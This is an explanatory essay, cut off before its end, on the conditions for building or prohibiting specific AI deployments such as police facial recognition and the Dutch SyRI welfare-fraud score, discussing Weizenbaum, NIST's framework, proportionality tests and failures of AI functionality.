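# Whether particular AI systems should be built: conditions for permitting or prohibiting specific deployments

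## What does it mean to ask whether an AI system should be built?

Most research on the ethics of artificial intelligence starts from a system that somebody has already decided to build. Researchers audit its training data, measure whether it treats groups of people alike, and look for ways to make it more accurate. A small body of work asks the earlier question of whether anyone should build or use a particular system at all, and on what conditions. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) found that research on responsible AI pays little attention to the choice to pursue a system, although such early choices determine which systems reach the public.

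Facial recognition is the usual example. The software compares an image of a face with stored images and reports the closest matches. Police use it to check photographs of suspects against mugshots and driving-licence pictures. Najibi, writing for a Harvard science blog in 2020, cited an estimate that by 2016 police networks held photographs of more than 117 million American adults, almost half the total. One can ask whether the police should have this software, as well as how to make it work equally well on everybody.

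The case for making facial recognition equally accurate across skin tones is that many commercial systems have done worse on dark-skinned faces, and a false match can get someone jailed. The Algorithmic Justice League, an American group that campaigns against bias in AI, names three people whom police arrested after false matches between 2019 and 2023, one of them eight months pregnant. Companies have tried to improve accuracy by collecting more dark-skinned faces to train the software. The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies AI's social effects, describes collectors in Los Angeles and Atlanta who gave Black homeless people five-dollar Starbucks cards in exchange for face scans. When Google gathered similar data, the activist Malkia Cyril of MediaJustice objected to both the method and the aim, arguing that nobody should be trying to make such an invasive system easier to use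 against people of colour.

The disagreement arises because facial recognition can hurt people in two ways. Errors can send the police after the wrong person, and a government can use correct matches to find out who went to a protest. Better accuracy reduces the harm from errors but increases what the system's owner can do to the people it correctly identifies, so whether it does more good than harm depends on the use. When a phone unlocks for its owner's face, a correct match hurts nobody, and making the system equally accurate across groups only helps. When a government wants to track an ethnic minority, correct matches are the source of harm, and a researcher who lowers the error rate on minority faces makes the tracking more effective. The legal scholar Frank Pasquale, in Real Life's *Odd Numbers*, asks whether the anti-apartheid movement could have developed if South Africa had possessed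 the surveillance equipment that China deploys in Xinjiang.

The writer Zoé Samudzi went further in The Daily Beast's *Bots Are Terrible at Recognizing Black Faces. Let's Keep it That Way*. Samudzi rejects the argument that better accuracy is worth pursuing because it would reduce wrongful arrests, saying that American prisons do not exist mainly to hold the right people, so fewer errors would not make the system just. Many people who want better accuracy would dispute that account of prisons, but the narrower point that a more accurate tool is also more powerful doesn't depend on it. Still, people who decline to improve the software are relying on getting rid of it, because as long as the police use it, withholding better data leaves Black people with more than their share of the false matches.

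### What is up for decision

"Facial recognition" covers several different things, and "ban it" means something different for each.

A model is a trained program. In face recognition, it turns a picture of a face into a list of numbers, so that two pictures of the same person give similar lists. An AI system is a model together with the software, data and procedures through which someone uses it. A police force's system includes the cameras, the mugshot database, the threshold at which two faces count as a match, and the rules on what an officer may do after a match. A deployment is the use of a system for a particular purpose, on particular people, in a particular setting. The provider is the organization that makes a system or puts it on the market, and the deployer is the organization that uses it. They are often a company and its customer.

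A ban on the model would forbid anyone to train or distribute it. This would prevent its use for phone unlocking as well as police searches, and would be very hard to enforce once copies were in circulation. Some proposals do go this far. In the LPE Project's *The Second Wave of Algorithmic Accountability*, Pasquale considers software that supposedly infers criminal tendencies from a face, and asks whether anyone should be doing the research.

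A ban on one system removes a single product from the market, perhaps because its maker assembled the database without permission, but a rival product with much the same model can stay on sale. A ban on a use, such as scanning crowds as they pass, applies no matter who made the product. Lawmakers can also restrict who may use a technology while leaving the technology itself legal. Najibi reported that Boston and San Francisco barred police and local agencies from using face recognition.

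Last, a rule can protect one group, so someone can oppose a system's use on schoolchildren without taking a view on its use in airports. At a 2020 conference session, De'Aira Bryant, then a doctoral student at Georgia Tech, used the example of American schools that were considering face and emotion recognition to monitor pupils. Her title was "When Not to Deploy (Yet)". Barocas, Biega and colleagues (2020) published the session's slides as *When Not to Design, Build, or Deploy*.

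How a rule defines a technology matters as much as which technology it targets. A rule against matching faces to names does not cover software that guesses a student's mood from the same video. For that reason, the Algorithmic Justice League has urged American lawmakers to regulate facial analysis, facial recognition and remote biometric identification together.

### From refusal to free use

The possible answers are also more various than yes and no. The table runs from the strictest to the loosest.

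| Answer | What it means | Applied to facial recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | A worker, researcher, company or community decides not to build or accept a system | An engineer turns down work on a police contract |
| Prohibition | A rule forbids making, selling or using a kind of system, with or without listed exceptions | A city bars its police from searching by face |
| Moratorium | A prohibition holds until a date, or until a stated condition comes about | The city bars searches until the legislature has passed rules |
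| Licensing | An authority must approve the system before anyone uses it | A regulator approves passport gates and rejects crowd scanning |
| Permission with duties | Anyone who meets stated requirements may use the system, without prior approval | Police may search if they log each search and publish error rates |
| Free use | No special rule applies, only the general law | A shop installs the software as it would any camera |

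Licensing and permission with duties are both forms of conditional permission. A deployer that needs a licence cannot start until the authority agrees, whereas a deployer under duties can start at once and the authority has to catch any breach afterwards.

Refusal is the strictest answer in that the person refusing builds nothing and allows no exceptions, but it binds nobody else, and another firm can take the contract. Barocas and colleagues note in their session abstract that the engineer or student who objects to a project typically has no say in whether it goes ahead. Refusal is also hard to recognise from outside. Chappidi and Singh call an organisation's decision not to build a proposed system "non-development" and its decision to stop building or using one "abandonment". Either can follow from a moral objection or from a lack of money. Chappidi and Singh don't treat abandonment as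 good in itself, since an organisation may also drop a well-designed system that would have helped people.

Barocas and colleagues ask whether people who call for a moratorium want to reject a technology completely or only to hold it back until rules exist. A moratorium hides this disagreement, but the condition for ending it usually shows which aim it serves. If a pause on police face searches ends when tests show equal error rates, engineers can end it by equalizing those rates, and someone who objects to *correct* identification has won only a delay.

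### Where the question came from

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was asking whether AI systems should be built more than fifty years ago. In 1966 he released ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's typed remarks back into questions. The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I* retells how a secretary tried the program and soon asked Weizenbaum to leave the room. Weizenbaum was appalled when some colleagues foresaw cheap automated therapy for everyone.

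Weizenbaum (1972), in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, complained that sensible people saw the danger in large data banks but let technologists frame the problem as how to make them safe, when a plain person would ask "Do we need these things?" He also asked whether the main use of speech recognition would not be to spy on private conversations. He rejected the claim that such systems were coming anyway, and called the excuse that somebody else will build them "thoroughly immoral".

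*Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) argues that there are tasks people ought not to give to computers. The central passage, which Berry quotes in *The Limits of Computation*, concedes that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, and may even get some of them right, but objects that they would do so "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". Because the objection is to those bases, a higher success rate does not answer it.

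John McCarthy, a founder of the field of AI, reviewed Weizenbaum's book harshly and saw nothing wrong with machine psychotherapy if it cured people. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) answered that lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, and that treatment by a machine would teach patients to see themselves as objects. Both men agreed that computers should not do a task that nobody should do. Their exchange separates two objections to a system that later arguments often blur. One is that the task itself is wrong whoever does it, as with tracking a minority. The other concerns who or what does a task that is good in itself, such as therapy.

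Weizenbaum had two weaker tests for which projects to renounce. The first ruled out work that ought to disgust any civilised person, such as connecting an animal's visual system and brain to a computer. The second ruled out work with irreversible and not entirely foreseeable side effects, such as speech recognition. Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, points out that Weizenbaum admitted these judgments had no moral force for anyone else.

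Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, replied that Weizenbaum's test would condemn nearly everything, because almost any interesting research on energy, transport or communication has unforeseeable side effects. Buchanan, a computer scientist at Stanford, also disliked the book's suggestion that a scientist who halts dangerous research need not explain why, which would leave the public and its legislators with no basis for judgment. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg (1976) wrote that speech-recognition machines, one of Weizenbaum's examples, might make mass wiretapping irresistible, but might also free millions of office workers from typing out other people's words. Lederberg did not share Weizenbaum's confidence in telling which inventions were dangerous.

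These objections seem right about the tests, but they weaken the question itself much less. Lederberg's own example suggests a solution, because wiretapping and dictation are two uses of one technology, and a law can forbid the first while allowing the second. Speech recognition has since become an everyday tool for dictation and captions, and renouncing the technology altogether would have prevented those uses along with the spying.

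The question came back in the late 2010s, when research on biased algorithms had become a field. In 2018 Julia Powles and Helen Nissenbaum warned that this research was not enough. They asked which systems "really deserve to be built" and who decides. They wanted accountability mechanisms that were outside the companies and open to the public.

Pasquale quoted them in the 2019 LPE Project essay and supplied the labels that stuck. "First wave" researchers on algorithmic accountability try to improve existing systems, while "second wave" critics ask whether the systems should be used at all and, if so, who gets to govern them. For mental health apps, first-wave researchers check whether the software understands diverse accents, and second-wave critics ask whether cheap apps are displacing trained therapists too early. Removing bias from the credit scores used by lending apps brings more people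 into the market, but this may itself harm them. Pasquale cites reporting from Kenya on app loans that cost as much as 100 per cent a year. Pasquale thought the two waves were largely complementary, since calls for limits slow deployment and give reformers time to work, but expected clashes over cases such as adding more minority faces to databases.

In January 2020 the main academic conference on algorithmic fairness, then called FAT*, held a 90-minute plenary session on the subject in Barcelona. FAT*'s *When Not to Design, Build, or Deploy* (2020) lists speakers from Facebook, Google's Jigsaw unit and OpenAI as well as academics. Barocas and colleagues asked how an engineer given a task should decide whether it is morally acceptable, and how to defend that decision to a boss. They also asked whether a technology can be regulated out of existence. One of the speakers, Jatinder Singh of Cambridge,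 also co-wrote the 2026 paper that still describes decisions not to build as underexplored.

### How it differs from the question of existential risk

People concerned with existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, also ask whether to build AI. They are asking about the technology as a whole, and whether developers should keep making systems more capable and how fast. The questions here are about one use at a time. A person can want to outlaw police face searches without worrying about more capable models, or the reverse, or worry about both.

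The evidence also differs. An opponent of facial recognition searches can point to arrests, and a critic of lending apps can point to the terms of the loans. Someone who warns of extinction has to infer what stronger systems would do from how present ones behave. Decisions about a new weapon or a new kind of AI companion also rest partly on forecasts, but people can already observe most of the harms in dispute over particular systems.

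A city can bar its police from using a product, a regulator can refuse a licence, and a school can take down its cameras, all without settling where AI is heading. Proposals about existential risk tend to be more general, such as a halt to training beyond some level of capability. People use the word "moratorium" to mean very different things in this debate and in the one about particular systems. Some critics connect the two debates by arguing that warnings of AI catastrophe draw attention, money or lawmaking away from the harms of present systems, which is known here as the diversion claim.

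## Which tests have been proposed for deciding?

Weizenbaum's tests for deciding which projects to renounce were so broad that they would have stopped most research. Later tests are narrower questions about a particular system and where people will use it. The main proposals come from two researchers in human-computer interaction, an American standards agency, a team that studied several hundred AI projects, and European human rights law.

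### The proposals

In *When the Implication Is Not to Design (Technology)* (2011), Baumer and Silberman complained that researchers in human-computer interaction, who study how people use computers and often design new uses for them, rarely concluded that a computer was the wrong tool. They wanted designers to ask whether a low-tech or no-tech approach would work equally well, whether the technology might do more harm than the situation it addresses, and whether it solves the actual problem or only a version that a computer can handle.

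One of Baumer and Silberman's examples is a proposal to put temperature sensors in vegetable gardens to show where tomatoes would grow best. They reply that gardeners have worked this out for hundreds of years and that a newcomer can ask the neighbours, which leaves no broken sensors to dispose of. Another example is a carbon calculator that shows a hybrid car emits less than a petrol car but leaves out the disposal of the battery and the option of buying a bicycle. Their questions concern "whether the system should be built at all" rather than which features it should have. They give no rule for how bad an answer must be before the designer should stop.

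The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce, is voluntary guidance for anyone who builds or uses AI. An organisation following it sets up policies and responsibilities ("govern"), works out what the system is for and whom it could affect ("map"), tests it ("measure") and acts on the results ("manage"). The organisation has at least two occasions to stop. After mapping, according to NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), it should know enough to make an initial "go/no-go decision" on whether to design, develop or deploy the system. While managing the risks, it decides whether the system achieves its purpose and whether work should proceed.

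NIST's *Map*, a chapter of the accompanying playbook, advises managers to look for alternatives without AI, set a risk limit above which they will not deploy, and consider not going ahead if they find the risks too hard to map. NIST leaves the limit to existing law, sector customs and the organisation itself, so two benefits agencies could follow every step with the same facts and reach opposite decisions.

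Saxena, Jung and colleagues (2025) observe in *AI Mismatches* that many projects fail because the task needs better performance than any available model can give. They collected 774 cases: 261 in which a system did harm, 64 widely used applications and 449 case studies from industry. They left out deliberate misuse, such as deepfake pornography. Five researchers labelled the likely causes of trouble and spent a year reducing them to seven factors, which they drew as three-by-three grids with the riskiest corner in red.

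Three of the grids cover the main questions. Will the model perform well enough to deliver the intended value? Will it perform equally well for different groups, where that matters? Will it make few enough errors, given how bad each one is? The other four help a team answer these questions by covering data quality, important facts missing from the data, how many errors users expect and tolerate, and how easily people can spot and repair an error.

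Two systems in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, show how the method works. Both use the same sort of patchy public records to predict which children will end up in foster care. Staff use the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to decide whether to investigate a report of maltreatment, so a wrong score can contribute to breaking up a family or leaving a child in danger. The county uses Hello Baby to pick out parents of newborns and offer them help, which they can decline, so a wrong score means an unnecessary offer. Saxena and colleagues conclude that a mediocre model is good enough for Hello Baby but far from good enough for the screening tool. The method's most useful idea seems to be that how accurate a system has to be depends on what people do with its output. The evidence that the method would work in advance is weaker, because the team tried the grids on six systems whose results were already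 public, and explaining a known failure is much easier than predicting one.

The fourth proposal, proportionality, is the test that courts apply when a government measure interferes with a right. The Hague District Court (2020) went through it for the right to private life, which Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects. The steps, or limbs, are:

- The interference must have a basis in law, clear enough for people to foresee how it affects them.
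- It must serve an aim that the Convention recognises, such as the country's economic wellbeing.
- It must answer a "pressing social need".
- No less intrusive measure would do the job (lawyers call this subsidiarity).
- There must be a fair balance between the aim and the intrusion.

Judges give national authorities some latitude on these points, called a margin of appreciation. A measure that fails any part of the test is unlawful, so an excellent aim cannot make up for a missing legal basis. The court weighs gains against losses only in the last part.

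### Seven criteria

With the overlaps removed, the proposals come down to seven criteria. They differ in what happens to a system that fails.

| Criterion | Question | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate aim | Is the purpose one that the organisation may pursue? | Rules the system out |
| A system that works | Can it do the task as well as the task requires? | Rules it out for that task |
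| No milder alternative | Is every equally good option at least as intrusive or harmful? | Rules it out in human rights law, counts against it elsewhere |
| Acceptable, fairly shared harm | Is the damage tolerable, and does it avoid falling mainly on one group? | Counts against it, and above some ceiling rules it out |
| Contestability | Can people find out about a decision and challenge it? | Rules it out if nothing else protects them |
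| Reversibility | Can the organisation stop, and undo what it did? | Counts against it |
| Consent or democratic authority | Did the people affected, or their legislature, agree? | Rules out a state system with no basis in law, counts against others |

The requirement that a system work varies in strictness. Saxena and colleagues call a concept infeasible if the model will fall short of what the task needs, though a team can make it feasible by choosing an easier task. Courts demand much less, as the Dutch case shows. A separate rubric covers predictive optimization, which means using machine learning to predict a person's future and using the prediction to make decisions about them.

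The test of whether a milder alternative exists rules out few systems if the alternative must be "equally good". An alternative that catches slightly less fraud fails that condition, and someone who wants to build the system can nearly always find some respect in which it beats the paper form. Relaxing the condition to "nearly as good and much less intrusive" makes the test stricter, but then it requires weighing effectiveness against intrusiveness.

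Prohibiting every system whose effects can't be reversed would be as sweeping as Weizenbaum's tests, but weaker versions of the reversibility test are easier to defend. NIST wants organisations to make someone responsible for switching off a system that doesn't work as intended. *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026) proposes that cities periodically re-commission the AI they use in public space, and lists sunset clauses among the terms for buying it. None of these measures undoes harm that lasts after an agency stops using a system, such as a family losing its home over a false accusation.

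Consent works for Hello Baby because a family that declines loses only the offer. When people would have to give up their income to refuse a system, permission has to come from a legislature instead.

### Vetoes and weighing

A criterion is a veto if failing it rules a system out whatever else is true. It is a weight if failing it counts against the system but enough benefit can make up for it. The same facts can lead to opposite verdicts depending on which kind one uses.

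Suppose a benefits office uses a score to detect fraud. The score recovers 50 million euros a year, but the people it flags can't find out why. If contestability is weighed against other factors, the office can argue that the money justifies doing without appeals, and its argument gets stronger the more fraud it finds. If contestability is a veto, the office has to provide an appeal or give up the score, however much money the score recovers.

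Vetoes protect people whose interests a majority would willingly sacrifice, but each added veto makes it more likely that an acceptable system will be wrongly rejected. If assessors wrongly fail an acceptable system on any given criterion one time in ten, and these mistakes are independent, then assessors applying seven vetoes would reject about 52 per cent of acceptable systems (1 − 0.9⁷). Each veto also needs a threshold. "Works" and "harmful" are matters of degree, so someone has to decide how well a system must work, how much harm is too much, and who bears the burden of proof when nobody knows.

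Weighing is also difficult because the things being weighed may have no common unit. Dobbe, Krendl Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard choices in artificial intelligence*, borrow the idea of parity from the philosopher Ruth Chang. Two options are on a par when they matter about equally but in such different ways that neither is better. Money recovered from fraud and the privacy of a neighbourhood might be on a par. Dobbe and colleagues argue that no formula can settle such a choice, and that the people with a stake in the system have to deliberate about it. This is a fair criticism of formulas, but deliberation may not settle the choice either, and someone would then still have to decide. When Mushkani had Montréal residents rate pictures of streets, structured discussion brought them closer on some criteria, but they still disagreed on others.

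In practice most tests combine vetoes with weighing. NIST tells organisations to balance risks, costs and benefits, but also to cease development and deployment where "severe harms are actually occurring" or where there are catastrophic risks, until they can manage them. A list of banned uses, such as the one the European Commission reviews, is a set of vetoes that lawmakers presumably reached by weighing. Having a few vetoes and weighing everything else seems sensible, and the arguments are then mostly about which criteria should be vetoes.

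### A welfare-fraud score

SyRI, short for *Systeem Risico Indicatie*, was a Dutch government tool for finding people who might be cheating on benefits, taxes or labour law. Public bodies such as municipalities, benefits agencies and the tax office asked the social affairs minister to run it, usually on one neighbourhood, and the ministry linked their files. The software gave points for each risk indicator it found, such as two people registered at different addresses who seemed to live together. Rarer indicators earned more points, and anyone above a preset cut-off became a potential hit. Staff checked the hits for errors and sent the agencies a "risk report" on each person who remained. The report meant that the person was worth investigating, but the agencies could not impose a penalty based on it alone.

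The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal involved a different system from SyRI. The tax office scored benefit applications to choose which to check, based partly on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and ordered them to repay large sums, often the whole benefit because of a minor paperwork mistake. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Saxena and colleagues cite the case as a warning about AI, but harsh repayment rules and the officials who applied them caused much of the harm. The scandal did not lead to any court ruling on SyRI, and the two cases fail on different criteria.

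Both systems pass the test of aim. In the SyRI case the state put social security fraud at 153 million euros and welfare fraud at between half a billion and a billion, and the civil society groups that had sued did not dispute the figures. The Hague District Court accepted that there was a pressing social need. OpenGlobalRights, a human rights commentary site, found this "somewhat disappointing", but the judges could hardly have said that fighting fraud was unimportant. One might still object that the figures measure all fraud, when the benefit of SyRI is only the fraud it would catch that ordinary checks would miss. There had been only five projects under the law by the time of the ruling, so this benefit can have been only a small part of those sums.

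One proposed test is whether the system works. The claimants said that the SyRI projects had produced nothing. The Hague District Court answered that the state did not have to prove effectiveness beforehand, and that SyRI was "not an unsuitable instrument". Under the approach of Saxena and colleagues, a moderately accurate SyRI could pass, because a hit led only to a possible investigation. They contrast a bank's fraud alarm, which holds a payment until someone reviews it, with Fraud Detect, which Thomson Reuters sells to American benefits agencies. Fraud Detect automatically denies or suspends applications, and they report that it left about 600,000 people in California without essential services. The Dutch childcare system clearly lacked the high accuracy it needed, given what officials did to the people they suspected.

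**Milder alternatives.** The claimants suggested demanding more proof when people apply, which would leave less to investigate afterwards. The Hague District Court found too little evidence that this would work. It also isn't clearly milder, because stricter checks burden every honest applicant, including people who struggle with forms, whereas SyRI intruded on whole neighbourhoods without most residents noticing.

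**Harm and its distribution.** The state confirmed that it had used SyRI only in "problem districts". The claimants argued that if inspectors look harder in poor areas, they will find more fraud there, which then confirms the areas' reputation. The Hague District Court held that this targeting was not necessarily unlawful. It saw a risk that SyRI would make biased connections, based for instance on low income or an immigrant background. But the state had kept the risk model secret, so the court could not tell whether the safeguards dealt with this risk, and it did not find that SyRI discriminated. In the childcare scandal the harm was plain, and a criterion that counts harm would judge that system far worse than SyRI.

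SyRI failed the test of **contestability**. The authorities had no duty to tell people that they had processed their data or filed a risk report about them, and a report could stay on a register for up to two years. The law listed 17 categories of data, and The Hague District Court remarked that it was hard to imagine any personal data that did not qualify. People could hardly defend themselves against a report without knowing the indicators used. Parents in the childcare case at least knew that the tax office was accusing them, but this did not protect them.

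One proposed test is whether a deployment can be reversed. The state could switch SyRI off, and it had to destroy data on unflagged people within four weeks of the analysis, but switching off the childcare model would not have cancelled any parent's debt.

**Democratic authority.** The Dutch parliament had given SyRI a legal basis from January 2014, so the system had as much democratic backing as most government programmes. The Hague District Court still ruled against it because its safeguards were inadequate, and therefore left open whether the law was clear enough.

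The ruling combined weighing with a veto. The judges described the part of the test that SyRI failed as a balance between the state's interest in fighting fraud and the system's intrusion into people's lives. They could not judge how serious the intrusion was, because the state had disclosed neither the model nor how it had tested it. They concluded that nobody could say the intrusion was always proportionate without insight into the model or legal safeguards to compensate for the lack of it, so secrecy was in effect a veto unless such safeguards existed.

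The Hague District Court struck down the SyRI law "in its current form", but said that using risk profiles was not in itself contrary to Article 8. A government that published its indicators, used less data and had an independent body approve each project could probably have built something similar. People who think the state should never run this kind of search on poor neighbourhoods won the case, but the court's reasoning would not help them challenge the improved version.

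Some of the criteria also conflict, so improving a system on one makes it worse on another. The state kept SyRI's indicators secret on the grounds that people would change their behaviour if they knew them. That may well be true, in which case making SyRI contestable would have made it less effective. Saxena and colleagues found several systems whose makers withheld information about errors for the same reason.

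Criteria can also conflict over data. By the standards of *AI Mismatches*, a fraud model is dangerous if it lacks facts that a caseworker would consider, such as a recent change in someone's life or the number of their dependents. Collecting more data could fix this, but the Dutch judges objected that SyRI could already draw on too much, and data protection law requires agencies to use no more than they need. A model limited to an acceptable amount of data might perform too poorly to be useful, in which case the agency should drop the project. A team that looks at one criterion at a time could easily miss this, because each problem seems solvable on its own.

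### Do the tests assume that the project will go ahead?

The main objection to all such tests is that they come too late and the wrong people apply them. By the time anyone fills in a risk form, the project has a budget, a supplier and perhaps a minister who has announced it. The form then becomes a list of things to fix. Saxena and colleagues make this complaint about methods for removing bias, which in their view treat a flawed system as something to fix and leave out the question of "what developers should choose not to build".

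One can make much the same complaint about their own method and about NIST's. A team whose idea falls in a red square can adjust it until it falls in a paler one, and where work in a risky zone is "unavoidable", the advice is to mitigate the risk. Under the NIST framework, the organisation that wants the system maps the risks, chooses how much risk to tolerate and decides whether to proceed. Even Baumer and Silberman end with a paragraph headed "Don't Stop Building", though they mean only that they do not oppose technology in general.

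SyRI is good evidence for the objection, because it had procedures of this kind. Each agency had to check that the project needed its own data, but nobody assessed the combined data. A national steering group advised on projects, but its members came from bodies with an interest in catching fraud, and the minister did not have to follow its advice. The state assessed the effect on privacy once, for the law as a whole, and not for each project. The Hague District Court found that these procedures did not provide an independent review.

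One proposal is to ask whether a system should be built while the project is still only an idea. Saxena and colleagues intend their grids for this stage, when little is lost by dropping the project. Allegheny County turned to the lower-risk idea behind Hello Baby only after its screening tool had harmed families and drawn heavy criticism. Another proposal is to commit to a limit in advance. NIST suggests that managers write down the maximum risk before they see the results, which makes it harder to decide afterwards that the actual risk is tolerable. NIST also recommends in its playbook that these decisions be independent of anyone's financial or reputational interests. This is good advice, but it is voluntary, and the guidance can change. According to a notice above NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), the agency is revising the framework, and the White House told it in July 2025 to remove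 references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

The better reply is to have someone outside the project apply the test and to give them the power to stop the project. The proportionality test stopped SyRI because privacy groups could sue and judges could strike down the law. But the ruling came six years after the law took effect, and it depended on organisations with the money and patience to bring a case. An independent body that had to approve each project could have applied the same test before any agency linked its files.

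## Does the system do what it claims, and could it?

The Dutch judges struck down SyRI without establishing whether it was good at finding fraud. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues that scholars and policymakers, including many critics of AI, often skip that question too when they debate AI ethics. They assume that a system works and go on to ask whether it is fair, explainable or open to misuse. Auditors of hiring software, for example, mostly check that it selects applicants from each protected group at no less than four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group, a test that software choosing by lottery would pass. They rarely check whether the people it selects are good at the job.

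Many systems in use do not work. Michigan's MIDAS program falsely flagged more than 20,000 people for unemployment-benefit fraud. One of them, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. New York's transit authority went ahead with facial recognition after a pilot with a reported error rate of 100 per cent. Critics can overrate a technology as easily as its sellers do, which Raji and colleagues call "criti-hype", Lee Vinsel's term. The consulting firm Cambridge Analytica's product was barely better than chance at scoring personality, yet many people feared that the firm could use voters' personalities to steer them.

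Raji and colleagues think that asking whether a product works makes some decisions easy, because a product that doesn't work has no benefits to weigh against its drawbacks. This is right about benefits to the public, but a buyer can still gain from a system that fails at its task. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, suspects that many employers don't care whether hiring software can identify good workers. The software saves them money and gives them a legal defence, and their old interviews weren't very good either. If so, the market will not get rid of hiring software that doesn't work.

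### Three kinds of failure

Raji and colleagues started from a database of more than 800 AI controversies and kept 283, from 2012 to 2021, in which the technology itself had failed. They sorted the failures into impossible tasks, engineering failures, failures after deployment, and false or misleading claims about what a product can do. Someone deciding whether to build a system mainly needs to know whether more work could make it succeed. For that, it is more useful to ask whether the engineers did a poor job, whether anyone can measure the thing they want to predict, and whether the data contain any information about it.

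Idaho's formula for Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes, was poorly engineered. In 2011 the state set out to calculate how much assistance to give people with developmental and intellectual disabilities. Its records had so many errors that staff threw out two-thirds of them before deriving the formula, and the officials who heard appeals said they had neither the authority nor the expertise to question the results. A competent team with clean records and a working appeals process could have done better.

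Predictive policing software forecasts where crimes will happen or who will commit them, so its developers need accurate records of crimes. They have only records of reports and arrests, which also depend on who calls the police and where officers patrol. Raji and colleagues say that the data needed for the task "does not and will never exist". The software may predict arrests very well, but nobody can find out how well it predicts crime.

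What developers can measure may vary from place to place. American patient records are fragmented and often wrong, partly because hospitals keep them with billing in mind. IBM and the cancer hospital MD Anderson tried to learn from leukaemia patients' records, but the software handled the timing of treatments badly, and the hospital gave up after spending $62 million. A health service with complete, linked records might have succeeded.

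### Reading people from their faces

In the third kind of failure, the data contain no information about what the system is supposed to predict. In 2020 researchers at Harrisburg University announced software that they said would predict from a photograph whether someone was a criminal, "with no racial bias". The Coalition for Critical Technology replied in an open letter that a person's looks could plausibly be linked to crime only because the category of "criminality" is biased. Software trained on pictures of convicts would learn whom the police and courts had picked out, and its output would wrongly be presented as a fact about faces.

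In *To Be, Or Not To Be?*, Sharma (2024) uses the term "Impossible AI" for systems whose makers promise something no system could do, such as software said to detect criminality, sexual orientation or emotion. Some of this software is on sale. The Israeli company Faception says it can tell from a face whether someone is a terrorist, and compares its product's objectivity to a blood test's.

The reasons for calling these tasks impossible differ. Sharma argues that criminality is not a human trait, so there is nothing to detect. Sexual orientation is real, but in Sharma's view nobody can map a subjective social construct onto physical features. Emotions are real too, and they do affect facial movements, but emotion recognition relies on the theory that each inner state has a uniform outward expression. Researchers have repeatedly found that the link between emotion and expression is unreliable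 and differs between cultures.

The argument is convincing for criminality and less settled for the other two. Sharma concedes the classifications are contentious and takes them from the literature without defending them. "Impossible" may also be too strong, because a program could beat chance on a particular set of photographs by picking up grooming, glasses or pose. Narayanan describes a test of Retorio, a tool that scores job applicants on video. The same video scored much higher after the testers digitally added a bookshelf or glasses. A tool that relies on such cues will fail on people who dress differently, but a government that persecutes gay people might use it anyway, and everyone the tool labelled gay would be in danger.

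Experts disagree most about emotion recognition. The AI Now Institute said in 2019 that the technology might not be valid at all, yet proposed prohibiting it only for high-stakes decisions. The Brookings Institution wanted to keep it out of federal law enforcement but saw enough promise to allow further research. The European Union has banned it in workplaces and schools. The evidence against inferring a feeling from a facial expression alone seems strong enough to justify keeping such software out of decisions about jobs or arrests, but it does not prove that machines could never judge a person's mood.

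### Which verdicts could better models overturn?

A judgment that a system is poorly engineered can go out of date. Raji and colleagues give the example of a language model in Google's search engine that missed a negation, so a user who asked what to do during a seizure got a list of things not to do. That was a weakness of the models of the time and is no reason to reject later ones.

A better model does not help if nobody can measure what it is meant to predict. It will find the patterns in arrest records more efficiently, including those that exist because police patrol some streets more than others. Surveys that ask people about crimes they never reported could help, but they would not identify who committed the crimes. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) adapts Raji and colleagues' categories to general-purpose AI and similarly distinguishes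 tasks that a given system cannot do from tasks that need inherently inaccessible information, such as information that exists in no form a computer can read.

If the input contains no information about what a system is meant to detect, a more capable model can't detect it either. But this limit applies only to that input. A system that analyzes what someone says and how they say it has much more information than one that analyzes a photograph. The arguments against reading emotions from faces don't establish how accurate the speech-based system would be, and people would have to test it.

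Predictions about people's lives are harder to classify. Some relevant facts are not recorded in any file, and others do not exist yet because the person has not decided what to do.

### The case against predictive optimization

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue against predictive optimization as a class, meaning all systems that use machine learning to predict future outcomes and base decisions about individuals on those predictions. A college would be using predictive optimization if it admitted the applicants whom a model predicted would earn the highest first-year grades. The definition excludes a fixed rule about test scores, because it involves no learning, and a model that imitates past admissions officers, because it copies judgments rather than predicting events. It also excludes software that sends patrols to particular streets, because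 that software makes no decisions about individuals.

Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages and found 47 potential examples. They chose eight that were widespread, had serious consequences, were still in use and had enough documentation to study, then described what each one predicts.

| System | What its users want to know | What it predicts | What they decide |
|---|---|---|---|
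| COMPAS | Whether a defendant is safe to release | Re-arrest within two years, or a missed court date | Release or bail |
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Whether a child is being mistreated | Foster care or repeated reports within two years | Whether to investigate |
| HireVue | Who will do a job well | A measure of success after hiring, such as sales | Whom to interview or hire |
| EAB Navigate | Which students will drop out | Varies, for example graduation within four years | Whom to offer help |
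| Upstart | Who is creditworthy | Repayment or future salary | Whether to lend, and at what rate |
| Facebook's suicide tool | Who is at risk of suicide | Whether someone would be assessed as high-risk | Whom to refer for a welfare check |
| Optum ImpactPro | Who needs medical care | Healthcare costs | Whom to put in a programme for high-risk patients |
| Velogica | Who is a bad risk for life insurance | Death or a lapsed policy | Whether to insure, and at what price |

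Developers sell these systems as accurate, fair and efficient. Wang and colleagues raise seven objections, which follow the steps of building and using such a system.

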